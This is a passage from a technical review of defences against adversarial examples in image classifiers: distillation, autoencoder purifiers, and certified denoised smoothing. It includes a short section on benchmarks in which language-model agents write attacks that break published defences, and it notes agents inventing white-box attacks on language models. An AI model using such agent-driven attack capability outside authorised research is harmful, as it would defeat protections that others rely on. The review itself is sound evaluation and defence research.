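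When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's denoiser and attacked the classifier alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, even though its training had included no adversarial examples. Training on damaged and repaired images had apparently made the classifier slightly more robust.

AutoAttack did about as well against ME-Net as the purpose-built attack. With 20 draws per step, it reduced accuracy to 18.2%, or 26.3% for the adversarially trained version. A standard attack can therefore be strong enough once someone recognises that the defence is random and adds EOT. The difficulty is working out how to adapt the attack to each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

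### Automating the adaptive attack

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether language models could break defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that works within a standard perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from research projects and 24 simplified ones from a course on breaking defences.

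In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Another agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer of the real defences. The number of real defences that remained at each stage shows where the best agent had trouble:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 of 51 |
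| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Half of the agent's 40 failures came before it had the defence running, often because of awkward code. The rest came from the gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a step with no derivative with the sum of the pixel values, which gives a nonzero gradient that is useless for an attack. When PGD failed because of gradient masking, the agent never found a correct fix.

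Results improved quickly. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, reports that several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Newer models are much more capable than those in either version, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the targets were language models instead of image classifiers.

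In the first version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, researchers developing a denoiser or a distilled classifier could have an agent attack the complete system many times before publishing. They could easily verify a successful attack by running the defence on the altered images. Failed attacks would be only weak evidence of robustness, since agents, like human testers, can fail because of a masked gradient or a bug in their own code.

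## Autoencoders combined with teacher networks, 2019 to 2025

Papernot and colleagues distilled from an ordinary teacher, and their student was about as easy to fool as the teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) instead used teachers already made robust by adversarial training, and passed much of that robustness on to smaller students. Other groups have since combined teacher networks with autoencoders, and some reported much larger gains, but on much weaker tests.

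### Inheriting robustness from clean images

Goldblum and colleagues wanted robust classifiers small enough to run on a phone. Their usual student was MobileNetV2, with about 2.3 million weights, and their largest teacher was a WideResNet with 46.2 million. Unless noted otherwise, their robust accuracy figures are for 20-step PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The first experiments used ordinary distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images at a temperature of 30, and varied the teacher. TRADES, in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

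| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
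| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.60% | 21.69% |

Goldblum and colleagues treat the 0.0% in the first row as confirmation that defensive distillation fails, but their set-up was slightly different. They seem to have trained their teacher at the usual temperature of 1, unlike in defensive distillation, so the student copied logits of ordinary size, and plain PGD was enough to defeat it.

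The students of the robust ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness although they had never trained on an adversarial example. But the more robust WideResNets passed on much less. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a WideResNet with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%. Including the correct labels in the loss also reduced robustness sharply. With a weight of 1% on these labels, the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, and with 5% it fell to 9.65%.

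This fragility is not surprising, because distillation on clean images fixes the student's outputs only at those images, while robustness depends on its outputs everywhere within the perturbation budget. A student can match the teacher perfectly on the training set and still differ from it considerably on slightly perturbed images. Consistent with this, Goldblum and colleagues found that data augmentation, which shows the student the teacher's outputs at more points, greatly improved the transfer of robustness.

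Training the student on clean images remains attractive because it takes less computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025) does this with several adversarially trained teachers, weighted separately for each image, and tests the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Clean-image transfer almost disappeared between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so success on such simple images may not carry over to harder ones.

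### Matching the teacher under attack

Goldblum and colleagues' own solution was to attack the student during distillation. They called it adversarially robust distillation (ARD). With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $\lambda$ for the weight on the correct labels, the student minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}(x+\delta),\; p^{(T)}(x)\big) + \lambda\, H\big(y,\, q^{(T)}(x)\big)\Big]$$

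$$\text{where}\quad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} H\big(y,\, q(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each batch of images, ten steps of PGD produce adversarial examples against the current student. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities on these examples closer to the teacher's probabilities on the clean images. In most experiments $\lambda$ was zero, so the correct labels served only to guide the attack.

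A small example shows how this differs from ordinary adversarial training. Suppose that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog. At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives the clean picture probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck", and the student gives the attacked picture 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus its target:

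| Training target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label (1, 0, 0) | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Teacher's probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.00 |

Adversarial training pushes the student towards 100% confidence that the attacked picture shows a cat. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) uses the teacher's confidence as the target instead, here 70%, so training does less to make the student memorise accidental details of that picture.

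ARD shares little with defensive distillation beyond the soft labels. Defensive distillation used no adversarial examples, and its apparent success depended on a high temperature, whereas robustness inherited from a teacher hardly depends on temperature. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled the robust ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2 on clean images, the student had 35.44% robust accuracy at a temperature of 1 and between 38% and 39% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100.

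The main CIFAR-10 results for MobileNetV2 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD from the robust ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD from the TRADES WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

The TRADES WideResNet was now the better teacher, although its student had reached only 21.69% robust accuracy when distilled on clean images. Running PGD for 1,000 steps, or restarting it 100 times, lowered the new student's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, ARD produced a MobileNetV2 with 27.64% robust accuracy, nearly the same as its teacher's and about five points higher than adversarial training achieved.

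ARD took as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours on one graphics card. A faster version, which updates the attack and the weights in the same pass, took about five hours and reached 37.07%, compared with 23.13% for an existing fast method of adversarial training with the same number of repeats per batch.

Some students were more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 distilled from another ResNet-18 had 51.21% robust accuracy, compared with 44.46% for the teacher. Part of this gain may reflect a weak teacher, since *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 49.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled MobileNetV2 into a copy of itself, the gain was only about one point.

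### Why a more robust teacher can be a worse one

The choice of teacher still matters with ARD. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two teachers across five distillation methods. ARD students finished with 40.07% accuracy under AutoAttack with one teacher and 49.62% with the other. Across a wider collection of public models, the teacher's robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's.

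Lee and Chung trace the problem to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods and found 5,217 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at each network's best point in training. For a larger WideResNet, the number was 1,559. These images rely on features that a small network cannot represent. They are not simply mislabelled or damaged, since bigger networks can learn many of them.

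A large teacher may be confident about an image that the student cannot learn, and the student can then reproduce that confidence only by memorising noise. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network. When the teacher is very confident, its soft labels are nearly identical to the correct labels, so distillation behaves like ordinary adversarial training and also overfits. The pressure to memorise the images that the student cannot learn disappears if the teacher is uncertain about them.

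Lee and Chung measured the teachers' uncertainty by entropy, which for ten classes ranges from 0 to 2.30. On the unlearnable images, the worse teacher was confident, with an average entropy of 0.059, while the better teacher was uncertain, with an average of 1.882. ARD students of the worse teacher lost 8.04 percentage points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, and students of the better teacher lost 0.40. The two teachers differ in other ways too, but Lee and Chung also varied the share of unlearnable images in the training set. Students of the confident teacher got worse as the share rose to 20%, while students of the uncertain teacher stayed stable.

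### Current results and the yardstick

Robust distillation has improved only modestly since 2019. The best method in Lee and Chung's comparison, IGDM (2025), reached 52.73% accuracy under AutoAttack with the better teacher. Zou and colleagues' method, DARD, gives the student the teacher's outputs on both clean and attacked images. Their ResNet-18 trained with DARD had 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.63% for adversarial training and 45.78% for ARD. Under 20-step PGD, however, ARD did better than adversarial training, with 50.71% against 49.68%. A one-point difference is small enough to depend on the attack, the teacher and the training run.

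Larger networks with adversarial training do much better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders on RobustBench, all measured with AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best clean accuracy without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the ranking dates from 2024, and very large networks trained adversarially on web-scale image collections have done better on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, there may be little room left for improvement. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% robust accuracy and predict that it will level off near 90%, regardless of the computing power used for training. They estimate that human accuracy would level off near there too,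 because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

A distilled ResNet-18 at around 50% is therefore far below the record, although it is also a much smaller network. Its result was measured using AutoAttack with full access to the student, but the autoencoder defences below have had no comparable test.

### Filtering the training data

Badjie and colleagues placed their autoencoder before the teacher to protect the teacher from poisoned training images. They poisoned part of the German traffic-sign dataset with FGSM and its iterative form, using a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 0.01$ (about 2.5/255), less than a third of the usual budget. The iterative attack took ten steps, each as large as the entire budget, so it could adjust each pixel value only coarsely.

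The system discards a training image if the mean squared error after rebuilding is above 0.003. Badjie and colleagues first used a threshold of 0.015, then lowered it with a library function that sets the value according to the share of images identified as adversarial. The teacher, at a temperature of 5, labels the rebuilt versions of the remaining images.

This threshold probably does not detect the attacks themselves. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, a perturbation of 0.01 to every value produces a mean squared error of only 0.0001, a thirtieth of the 0.003 threshold. The filter probably responds mainly to how well the autoencoder rebuilds each image. The average error on the evaluation images was 0.00819, nearly three times the threshold, so either a few images had very large errors or the filter rejects much of the data. Badjie and colleagues do not report how many images it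 discarded.

The student correctly classified 76.09% of the adversarial inputs in the test set. There is no matching figure for a student trained without the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's contribution is unknown, and it might even have lowered the student's accuracy on these inputs. Badjie and colleagues describe altering images but not labels, which suggests that the adversarial images in the training set were correctly labelled. Goodfellow and colleagues used correctly labelled FGSM images to make a network more robust, so removing or cleaning such images could lose some of that benefit.

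Badjie and colleagues also did not run an adaptive attack. The temperature returns to 1 for testing, as in defensive distillation, so the gradients that FGSM uses may be too small to be useful. Dividing the student's logits by 5 before computing the gradient would have been a simple check. The student can also leave an input unlabelled if it looks unlike the training data, and they do not explain how these inputs count towards the 76.09%.

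The autoencoder cleans only the training data, so no denoiser filters the student's inputs once it is in use. An attacker can then use the attacks on distilled networks that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016. The combination may protect against poisoning, but it does not make these attacks harder.

### A purifier with two teachers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Distillation-Based Purification* (Koo, Chae and Lee, 2023) distils the denoiser instead of the classifier. The two teachers and the student are autoencoders with the same design, each with 30 convolutional blocks and direct connections between encoder and decoder, much like the U-net of the guided denoiser. A separate ResNet-56 classifier, given ordinary training and then kept fixed, labels the purified images.

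The adversarial teacher, $f_{AT}$, learns to turn a PGD example $x'$ back into the clean image $x$:

$$L_{AT} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(f_{AT}(x'),\, x\big) - \log \sigma\big(p_{out} - adv_{out}\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error over the pixels, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The outputs $p_{out}$ and $adv_{out}$ come from the classifier, for the purified image and the attacked one respectively. The second term rewards the teacher for moving the classifier's output away from what it was under attack. The other teacher, $f_{NT}$, learns only to reproduce clean images:

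$$L_{NT} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(f_{NT}(x),\, x\big)$$

The student purifier $f_s$ receives attacked images. Half of its loss is its own reconstruction error, and the other half is its average distance from the two teachers:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_s(x'),\, x\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(g(f_{T_j}),\, g(f_s)\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(f_{T_j},\, f_s\big)\Big]$$

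Here $f_{T_j}$ is the image that teacher $j$ produces, and $g$ is the softmax, applied to the autoencoders' output images. The student therefore learns from its teachers only what a cleaned image should look like, not class probabilities.

The benefit of a clean teacher is unclear. In Koo and colleagues' description and diagram, the teacher reconstructs the clean image, but their printed formula gives it the attacked one. An autoencoder with direct connections from input to output can learn to copy a clean image $x$ almost exactly. Training the student to match that copy is then nearly the same as minimising the reconstruction loss it already has. If the teacher received the attacked image instead, it might copy the perturbation too, and the student would learn to preserve it.

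Koo and colleagues compared the purifier with two earlier ones, NRP and SOAP, on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except where the table gives 16/255 and in the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises Euclidean distance. BIM is another iterative form of FGSM.

| Attack | NRP | SOAP | Koo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 35.07% | 39.14% | 40.20% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 35.57% | 35.65% | 33.57% |
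| FGSM | 39.79% | 37.43% | 40.12% |
| BIM | 31.96% | 40.18% | 38.37% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 57.24% | 79.22% | 56.87% |
| AutoAttack | 12.34% | 41.03% | 46.91% |

They also removed the teachers one at a time:

| Training of the purifier | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 34.16% | 38.07% | 43.20% |
| Adversarial teacher only | 35.46% | 38.42% | 42.77% |
| Clean teacher only | 35.77% | 36.93% | 40.50% |
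| Both teachers | 40.20% | 40.12% | 46.91% |

This comparison, which Badjie and colleagues' work lacks, suggests that distillation helps. Using both teachers raised accuracy under PGD by six points, but using either one alone raised it by less than two and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. Nothing in the losses explains why the two should do so much better together, and Koo and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

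Accuracy is 6.7 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, a result that direct attacks on the whole system would be very unlikely to produce. AutoAttack includes an improved PGD with the same loss, so accuracy under it should be no higher than under PGD, apart from small fluctuations. Gradient masking would also be a poor explanation, since it would hinder PGD at least as much as AutoAttack.

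The order makes sense if the attacks targeted only the classifier, as Koo and colleagues' description of their procedure suggests. They attacked all the test images first, then passed them through the purifier and the classifier. AutoAttack's perturbations happened to survive purification less often than PGD's. Accuracy was highest against Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose very small changes are easy to undo.

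These results therefore measure robustness to an oblivious attacker, although Koo and colleagues conclude that their method improves robustness to white-box attacks. The results are low even against this weaker attacker. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy in 2017 against an attacker with full access. By the time Koo and colleagues published, the best result on RobustBench was about 71%, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. The purifier's main objective, matching pixels, may be partly responsible, since Liao and colleagues had found that this objective gives little protection even against oblivious attacks.

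The loss of accuracy on clean images is also uncertain. Koo and colleagues list 89.46% clean accuracy for all three purifiers, exactly the same as for the classifier with no purifier. Three different purifiers are unlikely to have all left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, so these figures were probably not measured on purified images.

### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) places an autoencoder $M$ in front of the classifier $F$ during both training and use. The autoencoder first learns to reproduce clean images, and its weights then stay fixed. Li and colleagues expect it to pull adversarial examples back towards the surface on which clean images lie. Vincent and colleagues had used the same idea to explain denoising autoencoders.

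Adversarial training then proceeds as usual, except that both the attack and the training loss go through the autoencoder:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F(M(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For distillation they built on AdaAD, a successor to ARD in which the attack looks for the point where student $S$ and teacher $R$ disagree most. With the autoencoder in place, the attack maximises

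$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(M(x+\delta)),\; R(M(x+\delta))\big)$$

and the student learns to reduce the same disagreement on clean and attacked images. The teacher is itself a product of adversarial training with the autoencoder.

The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are enormous. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy without and with the autoencoder, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
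|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.75% → 82.34% | 58.72% → 79.21% | 53.51% → 82.19% | 48.45% → 82.20% |
| ARD | 83.35% → 83.24% | 59.25% → 79.74% | 54.56% → 82.80% | 49.83% → 82.95% |
| AdaAD | 85.45% → 85.27% | 61.03% → 82.45% | 56.50% → 85.06% | 51.15% → 85.15% |
| Ordinary distillation | 87.82% → 88.46% | 41.24% → 64.52% | 9.39% → 68.10% | 1.86% → 77.74% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 21.36% to 36.51% for AdaAD.

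If the CIFAR-10 figures were correct, a ResNet-18 would have beaten the RobustBench record by almost ten points with the help of an autoencoder that has three layers of three small filters each. That autoencoder has about 250 parameters, far too few to model natural images. Lamb and colleagues had gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 when they added autoencoders to adversarial training.

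With the autoencoder, FGSM does more damage than PGD in every row, and AutoAttack does less than either, which is a warning sign. For ordinary distillation, which trains the student without adversarial examples, accuracy rises from 64.52% under FGSM to 77.74% under AutoAttack, supposedly the strongest of the attacks. In another test, a TRADES network with the autoencoder had 81.78% accuracy both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

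Attacks transferred from other networks give a very different picture of the AdaAD student:

| Attack | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, in the main test | 51.15% | 85.15% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from a ResNet-34 | 66.94% | 68.23% |
| PGD, transferred from a ResNet-34 | 64.27% | 64.24% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from a VGG-16 | 72.82% | 72.81% |

An attacker with full access could also submit the transferred images, so the student's real robust accuracy is at most 64.24%. The autoencoder's benefit also shrinks from 34 points to about one point or none. The main test should do more damage than any transfer attack, and it does much more when the autoencoder is absent, but a transfer attack does more damage when the autoencoder is present.

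The attacks in the main test were almost certainly computed without the autoencoder. Li and colleagues write that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary", because an attacker who targets it and the classifier as one unit would greatly weaken the defence. Their training formula already includes this combined attack as its inner maximum, but they report no test accuracy under it.

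They also offer statistical evidence that the autoencoder moves adversarial examples closer to clean ones. With the autoencoder in place, the average responses in the classifier's last normalisation layer to PGD examples were almost perfectly correlated with its responses to clean images. One would expect this correlation if the autoencoder had repaired the images, but equally if the attack had not worked in the first place.

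The networks that had adversarial training might not fail badly in a proper test. The attack used in training covered the autoencoder, so the complete system is much like an ordinary adversarially trained network with three extra layers. Its robust accuracy may well be close to the 48% to 51% that the same methods achieve alone. It could also be lower if the autoencoder weakened the training attack, as Tramèr and colleagues suspect happened with ME-Net. The network with ordinary distillation had no adversarial training, so an adaptive attack would probably bring its robust accuracy back close to 1.86%.

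Li and colleagues propose to keep the autoencoder secret by training many from random starting points and choosing one. They assume that an adversarial example made for one autoencoder will rarely work on another. But Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet, which relied on the same kind of secrecy. If an attacker discovers the chosen autoencoder, Li and colleagues also plan to replace it with a spare without retraining the classifier. This can work only if the autoencoders produce very similar images, which would make an attack on one likely to succeed against its replacement.

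## Denoisers with a provable guarantee, 2019 to 2026

Several of the autoencoders described so far protect a classifier only while the attacker does not know about them. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Placing a denoiser in front of the classifier is then an easier problem, because the denoiser only has to remove noise the defender added, instead of a perturbation an attacker chose.

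### Randomized smoothing

Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each pixel value receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the majority class has a probability of at least $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$, then $g$ gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

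$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud moves by $\delta$ too, but much of it still covers the same region, where $f$ gives the same labels as before. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It is one whose class boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, and its majority probability falls to

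$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the majority disappears. Every other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes. No formula based on $p$ alone can give a stronger guarantee, because the classifier might be the one with the flat boundary.

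Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts that class. They then use the count to calculate a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the network predicts the class for 90,000 copies, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If the bound is one half or lower, the procedure abstains. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly and for which $R$ is at least that large.

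### Why a masked gradient cannot inflate the radius

The calculation counts labels and uses no gradients, and the theorem assumes nothing about $f$. The temperature change that hides a distilled network's gradient leaves every label unchanged, so the counts and the radius stay the same. A denoiser that rounds pixel values, or runs a network 1,000 times in a row, can affect the radius only by changing the final labels. The theorem also allows $f$ to make random choices, so it covers random denoisers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as a function of the class probability alone, which is why the certificate applies to any classifier.

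Weak attacks made the earlier defences look better than they were. In smoothing, a weak denoiser instead lowers $p$ and makes the reported radius smaller. The guarantee applies only to the complete smoothed system, so someone who deploys the denoiser and classifier without the noise and the vote gets no guarantee.

### Denoised smoothing

The vote is useful only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range of a pixel value, and ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues wanted to certify existing classifiers without retraining them, so they put a denoiser $D$ in front and smoothed the combination $f(D(x))$. They compared two training losses for the denoiser. One is the pixel error:

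$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\eta) - x\|_2^2$$

The other, which they call the stability loss, is

$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}\; H\big(f(x),\; F(D(x+\eta))\big)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives the clean image, and $F$ is the classifier's full set of probabilities. The stability loss has the form of distillation. As with Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, the fixed classifier is the teacher and only the denoiser learns.

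The teacher passes on much less information than in Hinton and colleagues' method because it gives only its top label, not probabilities for the other classes. Like Liao and colleagues before them, Salman and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the teacher's labels with the correct ones.

On CIFAR-10, at $\sigma = 0.25$, the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy than either the pixel error alone or the pixel error followed by tuning on the stability loss. Training took about 10 hours for one of the denoisers, compared with less than an hour for the pixel error. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues could not afford to train on the stability loss from scratch, but tuning with it improved on the pixel error for all three classifiers they tested. The table shows certified accuracy for the best denoiser at each radius:

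| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.25 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| With a denoiser trained without access to the classifier's gradients | 48% | 31% | 12% | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| With a denoiser trained with full access | 50% | 33% | 14% | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| Retrained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% | 21% |

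With full access to the classifier, the denoiser performs almost as well as retraining on CIFAR-10 but remains far behind on ImageNet. Without access, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser through substitute classifiers, 14 of them for CIFAR-10. Such denoisers also improved the certified accuracy of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks the researchers could only query. To limit the cost, they used only 100 noisy copies per image. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.933, so the certified radius cannot exceed $1.5\sigma$, or 0.375 in this test.

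Denoisers trained on the stability loss certified more images but left strange artefacts in their output. The artefacts do not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the predicted labels.

### One step of a ready-made diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover images from noisy versions of the form

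$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, but the two match if $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ on the model's own pixel scale, this gives $\alpha_t = 0.8$. The defender multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{0.8}$, runs the network once at that step, and passes its estimate of the clean image to an ordinary classifier.

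The ImageNet system combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, and neither needed further training. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also tuned the classifier on denoised images. "Best earlier method" in the table is the highest figure they list from previous work at each radius:

| Dataset and radius | Salman and colleagues' denoiser | Best earlier method | One-step diffusion | With tuned classifier |
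|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 33% | 57.0% | 71.1% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 14% | 44.6% | 54.3% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 6% | 39.8% | 38.1% | – |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | – | 23.4% | 13.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 56% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 41% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 19% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The gains are large at small radii. On ImageNet, an earlier method is slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2.0 by Carlini and colleagues' own figures, although they write that they beat all earlier methods up to a radius of 2. Each figure comes from the noise level that works best at that radius. The ImageNet system that certifies 71.1% at 0.5 uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and certifies nothing at 1.0. A defender has to choose one noise level, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the system certifies 67.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0.

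This system involves no distillation. Diffusion models are trained on a kind of pixel error, the loss that Salman and colleagues had found inferior, yet they did far better than denoisers trained through the classifier. This seems to be partly because they are trained on many noise levels. In a test at $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range. Certified accuracy at 0.5 also depended on the classifier, falling from 63.0% to 55.7% when the CIFAR-10 classifier, which had learned from a larger set of photographs, was replaced with one trained only on CIFAR-10.

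Diffusion models normally denoise in many steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the images were denoised in a single step. A single step leaves the image blurry but mostly faithful, whereas repeated steps fill in sharp details that may belong to a different object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise attributes extra variance to the additional steps. The fresh noise is probably the cause, because a sampler that adds none gave better results than a single step. At $\sigma = 1.0$, this sampler raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the network for every noisy copy. A distilled denoiser might reach the same accuracy in one run.

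### Distilling the denoiser

*DiffSmooth* (2023) shows that one-step denoising approximates the average of the images that the diffusion model could produce. An average of several plausible images may not look like any of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, illustrate this with a world that contains only two images, each a single number, $1$ and $-1$. If the noisy value is $u$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, one-step denoising returns

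$$\hat{x} = \tanh(u/\sigma^2)$$

For $u = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the result is 0.29, which is neither image. A consistency model, which learns from a diffusion model to go directly to the end of that model's noise-free path, returns 1.

In the example, however, both answers are positive, so a classifier that separates the images at zero gives them the same label. A sharper image helps only if the classifier handles blurred ones badly, which is likely for real photographs but depends on the classifier.

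Li and colleagues used a consistency model distilled from a diffusion model called EDM. They then tuned it to reduce the perceptual distance between denoised and clean images, measured with the internal features of another network. This resembles the guided denoiser's feature loss, except that the features do not come from the classifier under protection. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images:

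| Denoiser | Runs of the network | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model | one | 73.6% | 55.6% | 29.6% |
| EDM, the teacher | one | 76.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| EDM, the teacher | several | 77.0% | 60.4% | 34.0% |
| Distilled student | one | 77.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| Distilled student, tuned | one | 79.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% |

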